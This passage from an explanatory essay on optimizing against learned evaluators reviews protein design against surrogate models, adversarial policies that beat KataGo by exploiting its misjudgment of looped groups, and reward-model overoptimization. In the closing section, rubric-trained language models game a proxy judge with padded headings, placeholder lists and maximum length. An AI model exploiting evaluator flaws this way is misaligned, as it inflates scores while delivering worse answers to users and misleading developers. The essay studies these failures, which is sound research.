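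*What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests that addition does well because many gene pairs have nearly additive effects. This probably explains part of the result, but Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026), in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, report that the typical interaction in the Norman data is 46% of the size of the total effect.

Gijsen and colleagues also measured how much of an unseen interaction generative models recover. For pairs of drugs given to yeast, the models recovered 97% to 98% of the interaction when measured dose combinations surrounded the missing ones. For gene pairs, they recovered 66% when training included other pairs with the same genes and 41% when it did not. The models also predicted some interaction in a simulator of light passing through skin, even after the researchers had removed the interaction entirely.

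In the same simulator, with the largest held-out region at one corner, the models' overall error was only 17% of the size of the response, but they predicted the interaction no better than if they had assumed there was none. A pretrained DNA model in *BEND 2.0* (2026) also predicted overall effects much better than interactions. Its predictions for double mutations had a correlation of 0.500 with the measured effects, but only 0.046 after subtracting the effects of the two single mutations. Removing its predicted interactions lowered the overall correlation only to 0.493.

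The newest results are more favorable. In November 2026, *OCCAM* reported a model that beat the additive baseline on 111 held-out gene pairs. Its correlation was higher by 0.026 on pairs far from additive and by 0.013 on pairs close to additive. These gains are small, but we would expect a larger gain on the less additive pairs if the model had learned some real interactions. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that pretrained models also do better on some newer measures, and describes the question as unsettled.

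### Scoring an outcome as a whole

A developer might score an answer's accuracy, clarity and safety separately and add up the results, or train one evaluator to score the whole answer. The single evaluator can avoid the faults of addition for interactions that appear in its training data. Suppose a third drug C adds 1 to the value of any treatment, and the training data includes A with B but neither with C. A conjunction-wise sum can apply the known interaction between A and B to the three-drug treatment, giving the correct score of 3 − 4 = −1. Adding up the single-drug scores gives 3.

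But if training never shows A with B, a kernel model that scores whole treatments also adds up the separate values of A and B. Its accuracy on familiar outcomes may not reveal this, because it can fit every interaction in them. Some developers even want the score to be a sum. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal reward as a weighted sum of an answer's qualities, and notes that a label showing which answer people preferred doesn't reveal which qualities decided the choice.

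A network that doesn't default to adding component scores may predict the interaction correctly, especially if it has learned from similar combinations. It may also predict an interaction that doesn't exist, as the gene models often did. An additive evaluator can't make this error. An optimizer that searches many unseen combinations will tend to select those with large, positive false interactions, so scoring outcomes as a whole can lead to a worse selection than adding up component scores.

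## Proteins designed against a learned model

The experiments on gene pairs tested predictions for combinations that researchers had picked in advance. Protein design adds an optimizer, which searches a vast number of possible proteins for those that a learned model scores highest. A laboratory can then make those proteins and measure how well they work.

### Why proteins make a clean test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position can hold any of 20 common kinds. A mutation replaces the amino acid at one position. Each position is therefore an outcome feature, and the true value is a measurable property, such as how brightly the protein glows. Biologists call interactions between mutations epistasis.

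Protein engineers have often relied on directed evolution, in which they mutate a gene at random and keep the best variants. *Lighting up protein design* (Kudla and Plech, 2022) describes this as a laboratory imitation of natural selection. Searching with a learned model reduces the number of variants engineers have to make and test.

Several of these studies use GB1, a small part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. Its 56 positions allow more than 10^70 sequences. In *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* (2021), Gelman, Fahlberg and colleagues trained networks on binding measurements for 536,084 variants, including most of those one or two mutations away from the natural sequence, or wild type.

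With these data, we can separate failures caused by combinations from failures caused by a single feature. The data include nearly every possible mutation and nearly every pair, but no group of three or more. A design with ten mutations is therefore new almost entirely in how it combines them. A design with five mutations contains 16 groups of three or more, and one with ten contains 968. If most of these groups have no effect beyond those of the single mutations and pairs they contain, a model can predict fairly well by learning only single mutations and pairs.

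Predicting the effects of mutations at positions that never changed in training is a different problem, because a single feature is then outside its training range. All of Gelman and colleagues' models did much worse at such positions. In *Overcoming extrapolation challenges of deep learning by incorporating physics*, Barethiya, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved these predictions by giving networks the calculated physical energies of each mutation. The GB1 designs described below mostly avoid this problem.

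### Offline model-based optimization

Offline model-based optimization means searching for the best design using only a fixed set of past measurements, without testing new designs during the search. Researchers usually train a network on the measurements as a surrogate, a stand-in for the expensive experiment, and then change designs step by step to raise the surrogate's score.

*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts offline optimization with online optimization, which can test designs during the search. Online methods look for designs whose predicted values are uncertain, because measuring them improves the surrogate model. Offline methods often avoid such designs because no new measurement will correct an overestimate.

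In *Design-Bench*, a collection of test problems, Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) describe a central dilemma of the task. The best designs usually lie at the edge of the data or beyond it, so a search that stays very close may miss them. But the surrogate is reliable only near the data, so a search that moves away tends to find designs that the surrogate mistakenly scores highly.

If a design's value is the sum of separate contributions from its parts, unlike in the two-drug example, optimizing against a surrogate can still combine the best version of each part into a design better than any in the surrogate's training data.

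Design-Bench has eight tasks, including DNA sequences, molecules, superconductors and robots. In most of them, the training data leave out the best known designs. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst design in the full dataset and 1 to the best. The table shows the results of gradient ascent on four tasks. Each number is the true score of the best of 128 final designs, averaged over eight runs.

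| Task | Best training example | One network | Average of five networks | Lowest of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence of length 8 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Molecule | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Body of a four-legged robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Controller of a hopping robot | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 1.39 |

On the DNA task, the search more than doubled the best training score. On the robot-body task, it started from the 128 best training examples, but its best final design scored worse than the best of them. Using five networks reduced this loss but did not eliminate it, and changed the score by less than 0.02 on the four tasks not shown. The robot's body has 60 adjustable measurements, so the search could have failed because of single extreme values as well as combinations.

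Some of the "true" scores in Design-Bench also come from learned models, which had more training data than the surrogates. Trabucco and colleagues accept that these models may not always be accurate. They left out a task on fluorescent proteins because eight of the ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, too close to distinguish them. Laboratory tests of the designs avoid relying on a learned model for the true score.

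### The GB1 experiment

Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, made and tested thousands of GB1 designs. (The results here are from their preprint. *Nature Communications* published a later version in 2024.) They used four kinds of model, all trained on single and double mutants:

- A linear model adds up a separate contribution from each position.
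- A fully connected network can also learn interactions between positions.
- A convolutional network applies the same filters all along the chain, so it can learn patterns that recur at different positions.
- A graph convolutional network applies its filters to amino acids that are close together in the folded protein.

The researchers trained 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared their predictions along a path of accumulating mutations. The predictions agreed closely up to two mutations, then increasingly diverged, and some became implausibly extreme. The training data had left these later predictions largely undetermined, so they depended on the starting weights.

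The researchers built two ensembles from the 100 networks, each combining the networks' scores into one. The first uses the median score, and the second uses the fifth percentile, a cautious estimate that about 95% of the networks exceed. If 94 networks gave a design a score of 3 and six gave it −1, the median would be 3 and the fifth percentile would be −1.

The researchers then ran the search with eight surrogates: the linear model, the fully connected network, the graph network, three convolutional networks with different initial weights, and the two ensembles. For each surrogate, they looked for high-scoring designs with exactly 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations.

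Their search method, simulated annealing, repeatedly swaps some of a design's mutations for random new ones. It keeps every swap that raises the score. It keeps a swap that lowers the score with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score (a negative number) and T is a "temperature" that falls from 1,000 to 0.00001 during the search. The search therefore accepts most losses at first and almost none at the end, which helps it avoid getting stuck on the first good design it finds.

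The researchers ran about 500 searches for each combination of surrogate and distance, sorted the results into 41 clusters of similar designs, and took the highest-scoring design from each cluster. This gave 8 × 6 × 41 = 1,968 designs. Yeast cells produced the designs, and fluorescent labels showed which ones reached the cell surface and which also bound the antibody. Unfolded proteins often break down before they reach the surface, so reaching it is a rough sign that a protein has folded.

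### How far the designs worked

No training example had more than two mutations, but all the surrogates produced working proteins with five and with ten. Nearly all the five- and ten-mutation designs from the linear and fully connected models bound more strongly than the wild type. The individual convolutional and graph networks did worse, and few of their ten-mutation designs bound strongly. The two ensembles did about as well as the linear model, although they consisted entirely of convolutional networks.

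Most designs with more than ten mutations did not bind. The most distant design that did bind had 20 mutations and came from the cautious ensemble, but it bound much more weakly than the wild type.

Gelman and colleagues got a similar result in an earlier, smaller test. They designed five GB1 variants with 10 to 50 mutations, choosing sequences to maximize the lowest of four models' scores. They estimated that the ten-mutation design bound at least 20 times as tightly as the wild type. The other four did not dissolve when bacteria produced them, so the researchers could not test their binding.

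The successful design included four mutations that ranked below the top 300 by their individual predicted effects, but its predicted score was more than twice that of the ten best single mutations combined. The researchers did not make the variant with those ten mutations, so we can't tell whether the predicted interactions between mutations improved binding.

The sharp decline in Fahlberg and colleagues' experiment is partly due to the requirement that each search use its full number of mutations. At 50 mutations, a search had to change almost every position in the protein, even if the surrogate would have scored a protein with fewer changes higher. The experiment therefore measures how reliability falls with distance, but it doesn't show how far a search would go if the number of mutations weren't fixed.

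The label also differed somewhat from what the designers wanted. When the researchers individually tested five of the strongest designs with five or ten mutations, all five gave a higher binding signal than the wild type. But the designs they examined more closely reached half of their maximum signal at about the same antibody concentration as the wild type, which suggests a similar affinity. The researchers suspect that the original measurements partly reflected how slowly a variant releases the antibody, and that the models learned to improve that instead. This kind of error comes from the training labels, so a model could make it even if it predicted every combination's label perfectly.

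### Why simpler models did better

In designs with ten mutations, the linear and fully connected models repeatedly put mutations at the same few positions, and every mutation they proposed was beneficial by itself. The convolutional and graph networks spread their mutations over many more positions, including two regions with known beneficial interactions. Their designs therefore seem to have depended more on predicted interactions, some of which were probably false.

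The ensemble results support this explanation. A search guided by a single network can exploit that network's errors, which is an instance of the optimizer's curse. An error that comes from one network's random starting numbers is unlikely to appear in most of the other 99, so taking the median removes much of it. The median did far better than a single network of the same kind, so much of the loss at ten mutations must have come from errors that differed between networks.

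An ensemble can't remove errors that all its members share. If no training example shows that a group of mutations is harmful, most of the networks may overrate it. This could explain why the ensembles also mostly failed at 20 mutations and beyond. The cautious ensemble was the best surrogate overall because some of its 20-mutation designs worked. At five and ten mutations, the median did about as well, recovering most of the loss without extra caution.

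The fully connected network can learn interactions and did somewhat better than the linear model, so the ability to learn them was not harmful in itself. But the convolutional networks, which can learn more general patterns, were less safe to optimize than either. Fahlberg and colleagues argue that binding near the wild type depends mostly on separate contributions from particular positions, and that models built around individual positions learn these contributions more easily.

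### Proteins that fold but do not bind

The models' distant designs also failed in different ways. Those from the linear and fully connected models mostly did not reach the cell surface, which suggests that they had not folded. Many from the convolutional and especially the graph networks reached the surface even with 50 mutations but did not bind. The researchers individually tested ten of the designs with 40 or 50 mutations, and nine reached the surface at least as well as the wild type. One 40-mutation design from the graph network did so more than twice as well, although it probably folds into a different shape.

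Fahlberg and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the training data. Most of GB1's positions help hold the protein together, and relatively few touch the antibody, so a random mutation that stops the protein from binding usually does so by disrupting its folding. The convolutional networks may have learned general rules for folding and too little about the binding surface. A model that mostly predicts folding also predicts binding fairly well on the training data, but a search that uses it can find proteins that fold without binding.

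Part of the difference may instead be due to a yeast enzyme that cuts unfolded proteins at certain sites. The linear and fully connected models were more likely to put such sites in their designs, which may have kept some of the designs from reaching the surface.

### Accuracy on held-out variants

Before making any designs, the researchers tested the models on another set of GB1 measurements, which covers nearly all combinations of mutations at four positions known to interact strongly. All the models ranked variants with three and four mutations less accurately than those with one or two. The nonlinear networks did about equally well, and the linear model did noticeably worse.

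They also tested how well each model could pick out the 100 best variants from 121,174 with four mutations. The graph network found the most of these at every number of picks they tried. Someone choosing a surrogate by these tests would have chosen the graph network over the linear model, but the linear model's designs bound much better.

Several differences between testing and designing could explain this. The test positions had unusually strong interactions, which favors models that can represent them. The designs could use the whole protein, where additive effects may matter more. There are over 9 trillion GB1 variants with five mutations, so the design search had far more opportunities to find a model's errors than the test did. The designs also had up to 50 mutations, while the test stopped at four.

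Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, found a similar gap on Design-Bench, where a more accurate surrogate didn't reliably produce a better design. They trained five kinds of surrogate eight times each and measured their errors on high-scoring designs left out of training. The rank correlation between a surrogate's error and the quality of its final design was 0.23 on a robot task and −0.24 on a DNA task.

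They also proved that if a surrogate ranks all designs correctly, its top design is the true best one, however wrong its scores are. A measure of how well the surrogates picked out the best designs correlated more strongly with final quality, at 0.64 and 0.52. But the GB1 tests also measured ranking, so a ranking test may still mislead if its examples differ too much from the designs the search will find.

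GB1 may be an unusually favorable protein. Gelman, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering*, tested models on 11 datasets. Models trained only on single mutations ranked combinations well, with average correlations above 0.75 for most methods, including a linear one. But models trained only on variants worse than the wild type ranked the better ones poorly, with correlations below 0.3 on most datasets. GB1 was an exception, with correlations of at least 0.55 for every model trained on experimental data. Designers usually want to improve on the wild type, so success with GB1 may not carry over to other proteins.

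### Fluorescent proteins

The additive model did well on GB1, but other proteins can have stronger interactions. *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* (Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues, 2022) studied four green fluorescent proteins, with 26,000 to 52,000 variants of each and an average of about four mutations per variant. Additive models explained 59% to 82% of the variation in brightness among variants left out of training.

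Passing the additive sum through an S-shaped curve explained another 13% to 78% of what remained. With such a curve, a protein can absorb several slightly harmful mutations and then stop glowing after one more. As with the two drugs that each halved a tumor, the effects add up on one scale but not on the other. Because the curve always rises, it doesn't change which variant is best, so an additive evaluator could still choose the right design if it had estimated each mutation's contribution correctly. Networks that could also learn more specific interactions explained 86% to 95% of the variation.

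The researchers used these networks to design new versions of three of the proteins, with 6 to 48 mutations and 12 designs for each number of mutations. The designs based on cgreGFP, the most fragile protein, worked best. With 48 mutations, 50% to 60% of them still glowed, compared with 8% for the sturdy ppluGFP2. The researchers had expected the best results from proteins that tolerate many mutations, since such proteins should also tolerate a model's mistakes.

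The table compares the three proteins. Its second column gives the number of random mutations at which half the variants stop working. The last two columns show how often brightness differed from the sum of the single-mutation effects by a factor of ten or more. They count differences in either direction for training variants, but only variants dimmer than expected for designs.

| Protein | Mutations at which half fail | Training variants with a tenfold departure | Designs at least ten times too dim |
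|---|---|---|---|
| cgreGFP | 3.2 | 5.6% | 21% |
| amacGFP | 5.8 | 0.2% | 46% |
| ppluGFP2 | 6.2 | 0.9% | 64% |

In ppluGFP2, large interactions were very rare among the training variants but ruined most of the designs. The 25-feature example had the same pattern. The training data for cgreGFP contained many more variants that had lost their fluorescence because of interactions, so the network could learn which combinations to avoid. Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a fragile protein when training a model to design distant variants.

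They also report that an additive model predicted that 188 of the cgreGFP variants with six mutations would work, but only 61 (32%) did. All 12 of the network's designs with six mutations worked. This is good evidence that interactions matter in cgreGFP, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two models. The 188 variants were random mutants that passed the additive model's threshold, while the 12 designs came from a search for high scores. The additive model's highest-scoring designs might have done better than 32%, but the researchers did not make any.

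The recommendation to start from a fragile protein also rests on only three proteins, which differ in other ways. Wild-type cgreGFP is about twice as bright as wild-type ppluGFP2 and three times as bright as wild-type amacGFP, so its designs could lose more brightness before they seemed dark. Researchers could test the recommendation directly by training networks on variants of a sturdy protein that carry enough mutations to reveal its interactions, then checking whether the designs improved.

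## A board position that superhuman Go programs misjudge

Protein designers need a laboratory to check a surrogate's score, but the rules of the board game Go determine a position's true value, which is who wins if both sides play correctly. The strongest Go programs estimate this value well in ordinary positions and play better than any human. But they misjudge positions in which a large group of stones forms a loop, and a weak opponent can use this error to beat them.

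### Groups, liberties and loops

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by occupying its last liberty. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

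A cyclic group forms a loop around some of the opponent's stones. If the stones inside have two eyes, or enough liberties to capture the loop before it captures them, the loop can die even though it surrounds them.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's author describes how it works. A neural network takes a board position and produces a list of plausible moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The part that makes this estimate, the value network, is the evaluator. A search then plays out promising moves and applies the network to the positions they lead to. The program plays many games against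 itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner.

The network therefore learns mostly from positions that come up when KataGo plays itself. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. But the parts of such a position are ordinary. Any short stretch of the loop looks like part of any other long group, and surrounded groups are common. So are small loops, such as the ring around a single eye, which KataGo handles well.

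Wu edited many of the misjudged positions to find out what caused the error. Breaking the loop removed the error, even when the inner stones were still surrounded. It made no difference whether the loop's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the inner stones. The error therefore depends on how the stones combine, not on any single stone or local pattern. Wu thinks the training games probably included some such loops. Like the winners in the 25-feature example, they are within the training support but very rare.

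### An opponent that finds the error

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers fixed this with one rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. An adversary trained against this version found the weakness in cyclic groups, for which no such simple rule is known.

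The new adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, or visits, per move. That is enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. In smaller tests of 50 games each, the adversary won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. Yet it lost to human amateurs, so it was beating KataGo by exploiting KataGo's errors rather than by playing well.

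In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the loop. The early estimates may have been right, since even an amateur could have won from those positions, but the later ones were badly wrong because KataGo could no longer save the loop.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values, or activations, on two positions that differ by a single stone, with a loop that is complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. A later version of KataGo, which had trained on cyclic positions, differed from the original in similar channels. This links those channels to the weakness. But breaking a loop usually changes the network's estimate, so the activations have to diverge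 somewhere, and the comparison doesn't show what the channels compute.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without training against either program, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an amateur-level player should win almost no games against either program. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Unlike the networks in the GB1 experiment, different Go programs make largely the same error, so averaging their estimates would probably not help much.

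### Counting around a loop

In Wu's explanation, each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighboring points on the board, so information about a distant stone has to travel through many layers. A simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

Suppose a group has 20 stones and each adds one liberty. If the stones form a line, the count that reaches the far end is 20, which is correct. If they form a loop, the count has no end to stop at and keeps going around. After 40 steps it is 40, twice the true number, so the group would look safe. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. That would take more of its capacity but improve its predictions in very few training games.

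One reader doubted that this fully explained the errors, because KataGo correctly solves other problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that those correct solutions support the explanation, since the errors appear only when there is a large loop. He was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the scarcity of loops are the main reasons.

Wu gave a second example in the Go Magic interview. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false and won't protect the group. This test works for nearly every group, but in some groups that form a loop, two eyes that fail it still keep the group alive because of how distant parts of the group connect. People can make the same mistake at first, but they usually learn the exception quickly once someone explains it.

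### Training on cyclic positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the attack already under way. Within two months, KataGo's estimates had changed greatly in many such positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, using about half the compute of its original training. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still relied on a loop but carried out the attack slightly differently.

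Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* By then, KataGo's developers had added more hand-made positions and were starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from them. A retrained adversary still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, which used larger loops, won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

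The researchers also tried to cover more kinds of attack by training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeating this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The last adversary won 42% of games against the last version of KataGo at 65,536 visits, although its training had used only 26% as much computing as KataGo's.

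The table compares these results with those for a vision transformer that the same researchers trained. Each version faced an adversary trained to beat it or a close variant of it.

| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
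| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show which defenses work better. For example, the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that the extra positions made KataGo worse.

Tseng and colleagues found that, with at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo typically beat all the earlier adversaries, so it had kept what it learned. But it didn't apply those lessons to the next variation, even though the variations look minor to humans and are about equally easy for them to defend against. One commenter on Wu's explanation had predicted that such training would instead make KataGo forget earlier lessons. KataGo would learn to guard against loops in one corner of the board, the adversary would move to another corner, and KataGo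 would forget the first lesson while learning the second.

Wu attributes this to the many ways loops can differ. The outcome can depend on the size of the loop, the liberties of each group, which liberties they share, the sizes of their eyes, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Ten such factors with three possibilities each would form 59,049 combinations. Starting 0.08% of a million games from cyclic positions gives only 800 examples. A general concept of a loop would make most of these combinations easy, but the network seems to learn many of them separately.

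Training on loops doesn't protect against other errors either. Tseng and colleagues found an adversary that used a different method to win 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, apparently because it failed to account for a rule against repeating earlier positions, which made it illegal to take a stone back. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input includes a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

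### Other network designs

The weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly in every layer, entirely on its own self-play games. It reached the level of top human professionals at 32,768 visits, but with twice that much search it still lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. These losses suggest that step-by-step counting isn't the whole cause, although the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

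They suggest self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and weaknesses may never explore the positions it misjudges. This is compatible with Wu's point about scarce data, since the transformer's own games probably also contained few large loops.

The network's design seems to affect how large the error is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers played both against the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a loop. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.44% of 720 games and the mixed one in 23.91%.

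Neither network had learned from self-play, so self-play isn't necessary for the weakness either. The test was easier than those of Tseng and colleagues in one respect, because nobody retrained the adversary against the mixed network. Both networks predicted which side would own the stones in the loops, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. If the error is an average over those stones, a network that always predicted 0 would have an error of 1, so the mixed network had mostly stopped being confidently wrong but was not yet reliable.

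KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a service that analyzes Go games, reports significantly stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of these networks against an adversary retrained to beat them. In the March interview, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved" because particular combinations of factors still cause errors.

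### How far the case carries over

KataGo's search checks its scores by playing out the moves that follow. If the search goes far enough ahead, it reaches positions where the danger to the loop is obvious, which is why more search reduced the adversary's win rate. A protein designer's search has no such check, and evaluators of drug combinations or written answers usually don't either.

The defenses also increased the computing needed for some attacks. A new adversary won 81% of games against the final version from the nine rounds at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train that version. The adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training helped little. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds,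 finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

This case differs from most uses of an evaluator mainly because the optimizer was an opponent trained only to beat this particular program. That makes it closer to adversarial Goodhart than to a laboratory choosing its highest-scoring design. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the cyclic weakness before their adversary found it. The adversary's original training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

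## Optimizing against reward models and language-model judges

Go has rules for determining who has won, but there are none for determining whether a written answer is good. Developers of language models therefore train an evaluator on people's choices between answers, or have another language model grade the answers, and then optimize against the resulting scores.

### Turning comparisons into a score

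It is easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers use such choices to train a reward model. A language model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. If the reward model's scores for the two answers are r_1 and r_2, the developers assume that the person prefers the first with probability

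1/(1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2))).

This formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious. A reward model could fit this choice by rewarding any of these features, or by rewarding caution only in correct answers. Separating these possibilities would require other comparisons, such as a short correct answer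 against a long wrong one.

Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning changes the language model to raise its average score, usually with the KL penalty described earlier.

### The curves from 2022

In their experiments, Gao and colleagues used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They also used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. The label always favored the answer that the gold model scored higher, so the labels contained no random mistakes.

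They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score, setting the average for unoptimized answers to zero. The best-of-n results fitted the earlier curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the reinforcement learning results fitted d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the curves hold that far, optimizing past these points makes the answers worse than they were at the start.

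Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

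Gao and colleagues also ruled out independent, normally distributed noise as the sole cause of the decline, but the curves don't show whether interactions were responsible.

### Rubrics and two judges

These experiments used GPT-3 models, but the same rise and fall appears with newer models and a different kind of evaluator. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

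*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 language models this way on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge during training. Every 20 steps, two judges graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. GPT-4o mini gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, gave the gold score.

On the medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The decline was steeper in science, where the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

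If the gold judge were always too strict by the same amount, that would not explain why its scores rose and then fell. The judge could still have misjudged the style the model adopted late in training, but the late answers support its verdict. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every one ran to the length limit.

A rubric score is an additive evaluator whose features are the criteria, so it can't express, for example, that good organization is worth little in an answer without content. The gap between the judges comes from their verdicts on individual criteria, not from this limitation, because both scores add up the same criteria. Late in training, the proxy judge gave credit and the gold judge didn't on about 40% of the medical criteria, a disagreement Yang and colleagues call overclaiming. The opposite disagreement never exceeded 3.1%. Comparing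 the two scores can't reveal errors from leaving out interactions between criteria, because both scores would contain them.

### What dropping criteria changed

Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Tests still use the full rubric. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model, and its last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

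| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Overclaimed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. Unlike dropout, though, finding that moment requires a gold judge.

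The researchers ran each condition once, so the small medical differences could partly be chance. Results for smaller models were mixed, and dropping half the criteria did not improve the smallest model's medical results. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

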